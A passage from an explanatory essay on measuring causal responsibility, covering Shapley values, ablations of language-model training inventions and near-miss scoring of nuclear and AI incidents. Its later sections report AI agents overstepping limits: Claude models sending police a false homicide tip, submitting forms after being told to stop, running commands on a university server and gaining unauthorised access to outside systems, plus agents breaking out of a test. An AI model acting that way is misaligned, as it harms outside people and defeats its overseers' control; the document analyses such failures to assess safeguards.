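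Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with 11 voters, who could equally be a committee deciding whether to release an AI model. If the vote is 6–5 in favour, each of the six supporters is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If it is 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any single vote was decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a vote of 1001–0, each supporter has a responsibility of 1/501.

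These numbers can add up to more than 1 because they are not shares or probabilities. The six winning voters in the close election have a total responsibility of 6, since the result depended on each of them. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure does not behave like a probability, and Northcott (2008), in *Weighted explanations in history*, argues that several causes can each be responsible for most of an effect.

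The measure also deals well with triggers, because it gives an event no extra weight for coming last. Suppose again that volunteers can check 50 bug reports a day. If 51 arrive, the backlog depends on every one of them, so the first report and the last each have a responsibility of 1. If 80 arrive, 29 others would have to disappear before any one report was decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/30.

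When one cause produces an outcome before another can, the analyst has to represent the order of events correctly. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's has zero, because his rock never hit the bottle. An analyst whose model recorded only the throws and the broken glass would wrongly count both throws as causes. Similarly, a laboratory that finishes second did not cause the first release, even if it was ready to produce the same result.

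The measure's main weakness is that it counts every change equally, however likely the change was. If the committee's sixth supporter nearly voted no while the other five would never have changed their minds, all six still have a responsibility of 1. The measure also treats a rival one month behind the same as one eleven months behind, if both would have finished before the reading date. For R1 or ChatGPT, where the main uncertainty is how soon others would have acted, the replacement lag is more informative.

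Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is the responsibility someone should have expected to bear, given what they knew beforehand. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because none of them knew who had the live bullets. Degree of blame suits a review of a past decision better than responsibility does, for example when ten engineers each approve a software update and none can know which update contains a fault. Neither measure settles whether someone acted wrongly, because both leave out intentions and the available alternatives.

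### Dividing a joint effect

Sometimes people need shares that add up to 100%, for example to divide a prize or the cost of an accident. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, provides them. The analyst adds the causes one at a time, records how much each adds, repeats this for every possible order, and takes the average. For two causes A and B:

A's value = ½ × (effect of A alone) + ½ × (effect of both − effect of B alone)

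Suppose a company improves its coding agent in two ways. With improvement A alone, the agent completes 3 times as many tasks an hour. With B alone it completes twice as many, and with both it completes 4 times as many. Speed improvements usually multiply, so it makes sense to work in logarithms.

| Order | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A first | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.29 |
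| B first | ln(4 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Share of the total, ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 65% | 35% |

A therefore gets credit for 65% of the improvement. Its share would be 79% if the analyst considered only the order in which A comes first, and 50% if they considered only the order in which it comes second. The averages correspond to speedups of 2.45 times for A and 1.63 times for B, which multiply to 4.

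The method gives equal shares to causes that contribute equally in every combination, and nothing to a cause that never adds anything. It therefore gives each of the two merged fires half of the damage. For votes, its results differ from degrees of responsibility:

| Vote | Effect if one supporter switches | Responsibility of each supporter | Shapley share of each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | The proposal fails | 1 | 1/6 |
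| 11–0 | None | 1/6 | 1/11 |

The Shapley value requires much more information than the other measures because the analyst has to know or estimate the result of every combination of causes. There are 8 combinations for three causes and 1,024 for ten. Engineers can measure some of these by switching parts of a system on and off, as researchers have done with inventions used to train language models. For a historical event, the analyst has to construct a separate counterfactual for each combination that didn't occur.

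Lawyers can use such shares to divide damages. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, treat this division as a question of fairness and argue that the rules behind the Shapley value match basic principles of compensation law. They start from the *potential damage* of each person or group, which is the loss they would have caused without the others. Suppose a developer's error alone would have cost a hospital $1 million, the hospital's supplier alone would have caused a loss of $0.5 million, and together they caused a loss of $3 million. The Shapley value assigns $1.75 million to the developer and $1.25 million to the supplier.

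Dehez and Ferey also give the parties unequal weights when their misconduct differs. In the example, the two errors would have cost a total of $1.5 million if they had happened separately, so another $1.5 million comes from their combination. If the court considers the developer twice as much at fault, it can assign two-thirds of this extra loss to the developer. The developer then pays $2 million, including the $1 million its error would have cost alone. Dehez and Ferey consider a division acceptable if no wrongdoer or group of wrongdoers has grounds to object. The developer could object to paying more than $2.5 million, because the supplier's error alone would have caused the other $0.5 million.

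Errors that happen in sequence need separate treatment, and *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* develops a version of the Shapley value for them. Suppose the developer's fault would have cost $1 million, but an operator ignored the alarm and let the loss grow to $3 million. The operator's mistake would have done no damage without the original fault. Averaging the damage each party adds across the two possible orders assigns $2 million to the developer and $1 million to the operator, although the operator's mistake added $2 million in practice.

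### Do the shares measure anything real?

The geneticist Richard Lewontin objected that interacting causes have no individual shares to measure. In Lewontin (2006), *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, he imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks gives a fair measure of each man's contribution. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. He considers it even more absurd to ask how much of a plant's height comes from fertiliser and how much from water.

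In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober gives an example in which the question does have an answer. A particle accelerates under both gravity and electricity, and physicists can calculate each force separately from its own law and compare the two. No such calculation is possible for mortar and bricks, because neither builds any part of the wall alone.

Researchers often respond by studying differences between cases instead. They might ask what proportion of the variation in AI models' test scores comes from differences in computing power. Lewontin argues that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on which cases are in the sample. If every laboratory used the same amount of computing power, computing power would explain none of the variation in scores, although no laboratory could have trained a model without it. He also shows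 that holding one source of variation constant can increase the total variation, if it is held at a value where the other causes make a larger difference.

Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale. The coding agent starts at 1 unit of speed and reaches 3 with improvement A, 2 with B and 4 with both. Measured in units, A adds 2 and B adds 1 whichever comes first, so they don't interact, and A's share is exactly two-thirds. On the logarithmic scale, each improvement adds less when it comes second, and A's share is 79% if it comes first and 50% if it comes second. An analyst who reports that causes reinforce or weaken each other should therefore state the scale.

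Baron and colleagues extend the objection to every attempt to say how much one event caused another. They use the example of their own paper, where one author might have supplied the idea it could not exist without, another worked the most hours, and a third written the most words. The question of who contributed most has no useful answer until someone specifies what they mean. They recommend using the underlying quantity directly, such as necessity, hours worked or money lost, without calling it a degree of causation.

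They also argue, based on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, that no method can combine all these quantities into a satisfactory overall ranking. Suppose several measures each rank three or more causes. A method for combining the rankings should work for any set of rankings, and if every measure puts one cause above another, the overall ranking should too. The comparison of two causes should not depend on how a third one ranks, and no single measure should always decide the result. Arrow showed that no method meets all these conditions.

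Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the order of the causes, so this part of the argument proves less than it seems to. If each measure also shows how much one cause exceeds another on a common scale, a weighted average can meet all four conditions. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and Baron and colleagues are right that nothing about the causes determines which weights are correct.

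The Shapley value involves a similar choice, since averaging over all orders is a convention and a different rule would give different shares. The convention can still be useful if people know its purpose. A court has to divide damages somehow, and a rule that treats equal contributions equally is better than an arbitrary split. But the separate results are more informative than the average for explaining why something happened. For example, "A tripled the speed alone and doubled it after B" describes what the improvements did, while "A caused 65% of the gain" depends on an averaging rule that the reader may not notice.

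### Choosing a measure

Whether an event is pivotal depends on what would have happened without it, so the degree of necessity is usually the right measure to start with. The other measures are useful when necessity leaves something out, such as a redundant cause or how to divide responsibility among several causes. If the outcome would have happened later anyway, the analyst should report the replacement lag in months or years alongside any percentage. When the inputs are judgements, a range is better than a single figure.

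| What the analyst wants to know | Measure | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a past outcome depended on the event | Degree or probability of necessity | A counterfactual with a reading date, or data on cases with and without the event | Confounding |
| Whether a similar event would produce the outcome elsewhere | Degree or probability of sufficiency | Evidence about other circumstances, or the same data | Assuming that the new case resembles the old ones |
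| Which of two periods did more to set a long process going | Criticalness score | Probabilities before and after each period, and dates | Scores that change with the choice of dates |
| How much redundancy there was among the causes | Degree of responsibility | A rule for how the causes combine | Counting likely and unlikely changes equally |
| How to divide a joint gain or loss | Shapley value | The result of every combination of causes | Mistaking a convention for a measurement |

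## Worked example: which inventions made language models cheaper to train

Engineers can test an invention's effect by training a language model with the older method instead, whereas historians cannot rerun the founding of the European Union without Article 177. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used such experiments to investigate which inventions had, by 2023, reduced the *compute*, or number of arithmetic operations, needed to train a language model to a given level of performance.

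The main candidate is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Nearly every leading language model since then has used it. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier tokens. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once.

Researchers express the value of such an invention as a *compute-equivalent gain*. If the old method needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain *loss* and the new one needs 100, the gain is 3. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

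### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 published evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which loss falls with larger models, more training text and later dates. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, that pace gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues quote as the gain since 2012.

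Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive, and they did not see even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. Their 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, halving every 14 months gives a gain of about 210-fold, while halving every 5 months gives about 3-million-fold.

The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if better methods let laboratories use less data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could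 appear as 16.5% or as 93%.

In controlled experiments, extra data reduced loss much more than the fitted formula implies. From this difference, Whitfill makes a first guess that the formula overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Applied to the whole estimate, that would shrink the gain from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold, since 22,000^(1/9) ≈ 3. Whitfill warns that the results could differ for many other reasons, and recommends experiments that vary methods and compute separately. Anson Ho, the lead author of the original estimate, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the criticism could be devastating.

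### Removing components singly and together

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a system to measure how much worse the system performs. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain from some of the newer components.

| Component | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
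|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of signals inside the network | Before each layer | After each layer | 1.87 |
| Encoding of word order | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, which shapes each unit's output | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Schedule for shrinking the training steps | Cosine | Inverse square root | Under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues then reverted all four components at once, which produced something close to the 2017 transformer. If the separate gains multiplied, including a small one from a newer rescaling formula, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

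The paper explains the difference with a comparison to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts weren't designed for it. Someone who judged the modern engine by swapping in the old one would therefore give the modern engine too much credit. Any history that removes events one at a time from the present and adds up the losses can make the same error.

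The literature suggested that inventions left out of the ablations added less than another factor of 10. All the inventions together therefore accounted for a factor of less than 100 at small scale, far short of 22,000.

### How a gain of 8 became a gain of hundreds

The small experiments would miss any invention whose benefit grows with compute. To look for one, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs in a similar range, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

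loss = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*C* is compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain however good the model was, because no model can predict text perfectly. The *scaling exponent*, *α*, determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. As *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) explains, an invention that improves only the constant *A* saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, while one that improves the exponent saves a larger proportion as scale increases.

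The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If a transformer gets 10 times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) ≈ 24 times as much to match the improvement. Each tenfold increase therefore widens the transformer's lead by a factor of about 2.4, and six tenfold increases widen it about 200-fold.

The second invention whose benefit depended on scale was a better way to divide training compute between model size and amount of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models. With 100 times as much compute, their rule makes the model about 29 times as large and uses only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 10 times each in this example, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. According to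 the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, this change reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations and 7.3 at 10²³.

To estimate the total gain by 2023, they extended these curves to the compute used for notable models that year. They then added the smaller components and a literature estimate for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. The table adds up the gains in logarithms:

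| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.95 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The total is about a sixth of Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000, or 81% of it on a logarithmic scale. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions could account for the difference, or 22,000 could be too high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the factor of 2.6 in the last row before the total into progress of about 9% a year, excluding the transformer and the rebalancing.

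The measured 7.9-fold gain includes the later refinements. Without them, the original transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at small scale and, on the extrapolated curves, 352 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute. That lead grew without further inventions because laboratories kept spending more on compute. This made a single invention decisive, though its effect would look like a steady stream of inventions in a chart of efficiency over time.

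Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much training efficiency would have improved if compute had stopped growing. It uses the first version of the results, which found a 21,400-fold total gain from 2017 to 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer.

This makes it hard to say how much of AI progress came from inventions and how much from compute. Using Shapley shares, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better methods. But if the main method helps more as compute increases, part of the gain belongs to both, as with Lewontin's mortar and bricks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the evidence that past progress favoured large scales as conclusive, which is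 too strong for a result based on such small models.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Epoch AI points out that the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ operations (less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs), while the extrapolation goes to 10²³. Over that range, a small error in the exponents becomes a very large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of it in every case, so the finding that they contributed most is much more secure than the figure of 3,360. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930, as did Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for a 2026 conference.

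The LSTM's exponent is less certain than the transformer's, because Gundlach and colleagues could check their transformer results against other studies but found very little research on how LSTMs scale. The LSTM results also depend heavily on tuning. When they switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, an LSTM would need about eight times as much compute to improve that much, which is as large as the entire gap they measured between the LSTM and the modern transformer. Years of work went into tuning large transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

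The smaller inventions may also deserve more credit than they get. The exponent was 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically no difference. If the difference is real, it would nearly double the value of the later refinements over a millionfold increase in compute. A commenter on *We run out of data in 2028-2031* notes that similar refinements produced about a tenfold gain in nanoGPT, a public project that trains a 124-million-parameter model.

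Mixture-of-experts is a more important case. Gundlach and colleagues assume that it at most doubles efficiency at any scale. Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute, one of which estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations. According to a reader of MIT FutureTech's research summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, other studies found smaller gains partly because many comparisons did not allow for the different balance of model size and training text that these models need compared with ordinary transformers. With a sevenfold gain instead of a twofold one, the total gain would rise to about 11,800-fold and the transformer's share would fall from 72% to 63%.

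### The choice of baseline

A compute-equivalent gain compares a new method with an old one, and the choice of the old one can determine the result. A laboratory might train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but the same models would always be twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, which would show no improvement from year to year.

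Earlier estimates of the transformer's value vary partly for this reason. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7, by comparing transformers with a mixture of other designs. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used the translation results from the original transformer paper. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train and did at least as well as a rival that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of about 23. A similar comparison for the larger transformer gave about 50, so they estimated a range of 20 to 50. A figure for the transformer's contribution means little unless the reader knows the rival design and the amount of compute.

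### Data, later training and time

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so they could not measure gains from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment that varied both the data and the model recipe. The experiment combined one public model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a gain of 12.0, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

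Here too, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total. The product is about 44, but the best data and recipe together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15 times in six years. The article describes the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because their effects on test scores roughly add up. Their savings in compute can still overlap, because equal increases in score can require different multiples of compute.

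The explanations "mostly data" and "mostly the transformer" need not conflict, because they concern different periods and outcomes. The newer experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and measures benchmark scores instead of loss. It found a modest gain from model recipes, which is consistent with *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the progress to the transformer plus perhaps a tenfold improvement since 2018. But the gain from data may not carry over to large models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute and did harm at high compute.

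Ho now thinks that both data and scale matter. He doubts that design changes alone could explain the pace of progress since GPT-2, and notes that better data more easily explains why models recently improved without much growth in training compute. Neither experiment covers the training that follows initial training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models had the same effect as using about 10 times as much compute in initial training, but that move came after the period they studied.

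Counting operations also leaves out training time, which can differ greatly between two models that need the same number of operations. As Sanderson and colleagues explain, an LSTM has to work through a passage in sequence, while a transformer can spread the work over many chips. The figure of 352 therefore probably underestimates the transformer's practical importance. The growth in compute was also not entirely a separate cause, because laboratories had more reason to buy chips once they had a design that could use them.

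### Whether another design would have filled the gap

The gain of 352 over the LSTM measures the transformer's effect only if everyone would otherwise still have been using LSTMs in 2023. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019) considers a scenario in which the transformer's inventors never published, and predicts that researchers would have made progress in other directions. The paper presents an improved recurrent model, built partly to show that the field had abandoned the LSTM too soon.

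Later work supports that view. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, reached a lower loss than a transformer with the same compute. xLSTM uses less compute to combine information across a text, so the same budget can train a larger model. But xLSTM appeared in 2024, after seven years of research on transformers, so it does not show that anyone could have built it in 2018. The seven-year gap also does not measure the replacement lag, because the transformer's success gave researchers little reason to look for an alternative.

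Forethought gives a further reason to expect a shorter lag. The growth in compute that made the transformer so valuable would also have made it easier to discover. At small scale, a clumsy early version might have looked no better than a well-tuned LSTM. By 2026, even a badly built one might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers could hardly have missed it.

The date of that discovery would have mattered less than the figure of 352 suggests, because the gain depends on how much compute a model uses, not on when someone invented the design. If another team had found the transformer in 2021, laboratories could have had most of the same advantage by 2023, provided they had still bought the chips. The transformer was therefore very probably pivotal for how efficiently laboratories could train language models in 2019. The case is weaker for 2023 and depends on whether four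 more years of rising compute would have led someone else to the transformer or an equally good design.

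## Judge a failure by how close it came to something worse

Comparing history with and without an event, as with the transformer, measures the event's effect but misses failures that nearly caused harm. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That reactor was running at nearly full power, and the operators left the backup valve open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted.

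A *near miss* is a failure that gets past some safeguards but ends, because of the remaining ones or by luck, before it does serious harm. Davis-Besse was a near miss. The plant had much the same fault as Three Mile Island, but was lucky that it happened at low power. In 1978, anyone ranking failures by the damage they did would have put Davis-Besse near the bottom.

The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that an accident happens only when the holes line up. The danger of a failure then depends on how many safeguards it got through and how solid the others were. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where one failure quickly sets off another. Reason's model is easy to turn into a calculation,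 but that calculation can go wrong, partly for the reasons Perrow gave.

### How American nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored near misses for more than forty years. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that could have damaged a reactor's core if more had gone wrong.

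The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant owners must report certain events, and a contractor screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year, ruling out about 85%. Analysts study the remaining events using an *event tree*, a diagram that starts with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that path, then add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage to get the total risk.

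The analysts then change the plant's model to match the event. They set the probability of the disturbance to 1, because it happened, and treat any safeguard that failed as certain to fail. A safeguard that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, because it might have failed on another day. The analysts also allow for repairs that the staff could have made in time. The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that an event like this one would have damaged the core. It resembles García-Montoya and Mahoney's degree of sufficiency, because both hold the event fixed and vary the circumstances around it.

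On February 6, 1996, transformer faults cut off the outside power supply to a reactor at the Catawba plant in South Carolina. Both emergency generators started, but a breaker failed to close, which left one essential circuit without power for 2 hours and 25 minutes. Nothing worse happened, but the NRC estimated that these failures had a 1 in 500 chance of leading to core damage.

Some faults are discovered without any disturbance, as when a routine test shows that a pump has been broken for three months. The analysts then calculate how much the broken pump raised the probability of core damage over those months. They also check whether other equipment was out of service at the same time, since two overlapping faults can be far more dangerous than the same two faults a year apart.

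The NRC compares either result with fixed cut-offs. A separate NRC programme, which rates mistakes by plant owners, uses colours for similar ranges.

| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | Precursor programme | Colour for owners' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | Not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red |
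| 10⁻³ or more | Significant precursor, reported to Congress | Red |

At some plants the NRC uses a higher cut-off for disturbances, so that ordinary shutdowns do not count as precursors.

Catawba was therefore a significant precursor, but a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 scored 200 times as high, at 4 × 10⁻¹. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the seal around some cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency cooling systems. Workers kept the core cool with other pumps and improvised repairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that nobody had tested this backup equipment as thoroughly as the official safety systems, and that one mistake could have used up the little time the workers had.

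Scoring near misses also lets the NRC track a trend when accidents are too rare to show one. Its list contains at least 34 significant precursors from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s, 3 from the 1990s and only 1 between 2000 and July 2024, although more reactors were running in the 1990s than in the 1970s. A count of core meltdowns at these plants would include only Three Mile Island.

### Three safeguards around an AI agent

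The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose an agent helps manage prescriptions at a hospital and occasionally tries to make a dangerous change. An automatic filter fails to block such a change 10% of the time, a monitoring program misses it 5% of the time, and a pharmacist overlooks it 20% of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance that a dangerous change reaches a patient is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001.

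| Safeguards that failed in the incident | Calculation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.1% |
| Filter | 0.05 × 0.2 | 1% |
| Monitor | 0.1 × 0.2 | 2% |
| Filter and monitor | 0.2 | 20% |

Losing a safeguard that fails with probability *p* multiplies the risk by 1/*p*, so losing the most reliable one increases the risk most. The monitor is the most reliable safeguard here, and losing it makes harm twenty times as likely.

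Suppose a change gets past the filter and the monitor, and the pharmacist catches it. No patient is hurt, but there was a 20% chance that one would be. In forty other incidents, the filter blocks the change immediately. Each of these had a 0.1% chance of hurting a patient, because the filter might have failed, so the chance that at least one of the forty would have done so is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%. The near miss was therefore about five times as dangerous as the forty blocked changes together, and it would take 223 of them to match it.

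How often incidents happen matters as much as how close each one comes to causing harm. If the hospital had forty minor incidents every week, the chance of harm over a year would be about 88%, far higher than the chance from one near miss. The hospital would then do better to make the agent attempt fewer dangerous changes than to focus on the one that almost reached a patient.

Slow detection adds to the risk even if no harm occurs in the meantime. Suppose the agent attempts two dangerous changes a month and the monitor stops working for three months without anyone noticing. The chance of harm over those months rises from 0.6% to about 11%. If the staff had found the fault within a week, the chance of harm during the outage would have been about 1%.

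### Anthropic's October 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models did things they should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but this describes the harm they did, not how close they came to something worse. The table below lists what prevented greater harm in four of the cases.

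| What Claude did | What limited the harm | What a worse result would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the police a false tip about a homicide | The police's spam filter | A tip that got past the filter and that an officer believed |
| Submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department | The applications were incomplete, so officials did not process them | Complete applications |
| Ran commands on a university's server | No safeguard stopped it, but the model only wanted to finish a calculation | A more harmful aim, or a mistake that damaged the server |
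| Obtained data that a state agency charged for | No safeguard stopped it, but the data were public | Private data behind an equally weak barrier |

The visa applications appear in The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, and the other details in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic's own safeguards stopped none of these actions. This is partly a selection effect, because an action that Anthropic had blocked would not have reached an outside website. But the outcome still depended on other organisations' safeguards, or on what the model happened to be trying to do. The instructions for the task that led to the false tip prohibited steps such as logging in, but not submitting forms. In another test, the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to stop before the final submission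 but still submitted the form several times, because it expected another confirmation page.

The server case arguably came closer to serious harm than the false tip, although the tip got more press attention. A tip that passed the spam filter would still have had to convince an investigator. But once Claude could run commands on the server, its own aims were almost the only limit on what it did there.

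Claude sent the tip on July 18, 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until September 28, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on October 8, after checking the technical details, according to @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). It had found the tip by reviewing old transcripts, not through an alarm. Anthropic began that review in July, after OpenAI admitted that its own agents had broken out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, as Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* explains. A similar action with worse consequences could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

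An analyst cannot give these incidents a score like Catawba's. For the false tip, the calculation would be:

chance of harm = chance that the filter misses the tip × chance that an officer acts on it × chance that this hurts someone

None of the three probabilities is known. If each is between 1% and 10%, the chance of harm is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, which are the NRC's lowest and highest cut-offs. The spam filter's one success barely narrows this range, because even a filter that misses half of all false tips would have had a 50% chance of catching this one.

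One false tip also doesn't show how often Claude would send another. @IT reports that Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to find rare behaviour. A behaviour with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each run has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes several near misses. When the company checked recent tests run inside its own closed environments, it found several configuration errors that models had used. The models did not compromise any outside system in these cases. Such cases rarely make the news, but they are useful to an analyst because they show which barrier failed and which held.

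### Unknown failure rates

The NRC can draw on decades of records about pumps and generators. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers cannot calculate an AI system's failure rate in the same way. Modern AI models do not divide neatly into parts with their own failure rates, and a model's behaviour can change with each update.

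Testing provides only limited evidence that a safeguard is reliable. If a safeguard passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests therefore support a claim that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. Supporting a claim that it fails less than once in a million attempts would take about 3 million clean tests, and even those would not cover kinds of attempts that the testers had not thought of.

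Analysts who count real incidents must also decide what to divide by. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, which gives one incident for every 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which gives one for every 120 million. To calculate the failure rate of a particular safeguard, an analyst would instead need to know how many times a model had internet access and a reason to misuse it.

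Wisakanto and colleagues respond to such uncertainty by using broad ranges, usually one order of magnitude wide, instead of exact probabilities. Assessors using their framework trace how an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting could each lead to harm in society, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

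This is a sensible way to compare risks that differ greatly, and recording the assumptions lets other people challenge them. But the ranges depend largely on the assessors' judgement, and multiplying them quickly increases the uncertainty. If three steps are each uncertain by a factor of 10, the result is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. The method could show that losing both the filter and the monitor is far more dangerous than losing neither, but it could not reliably rank the false police tip against the visa applications.

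### Safeguards that fail together

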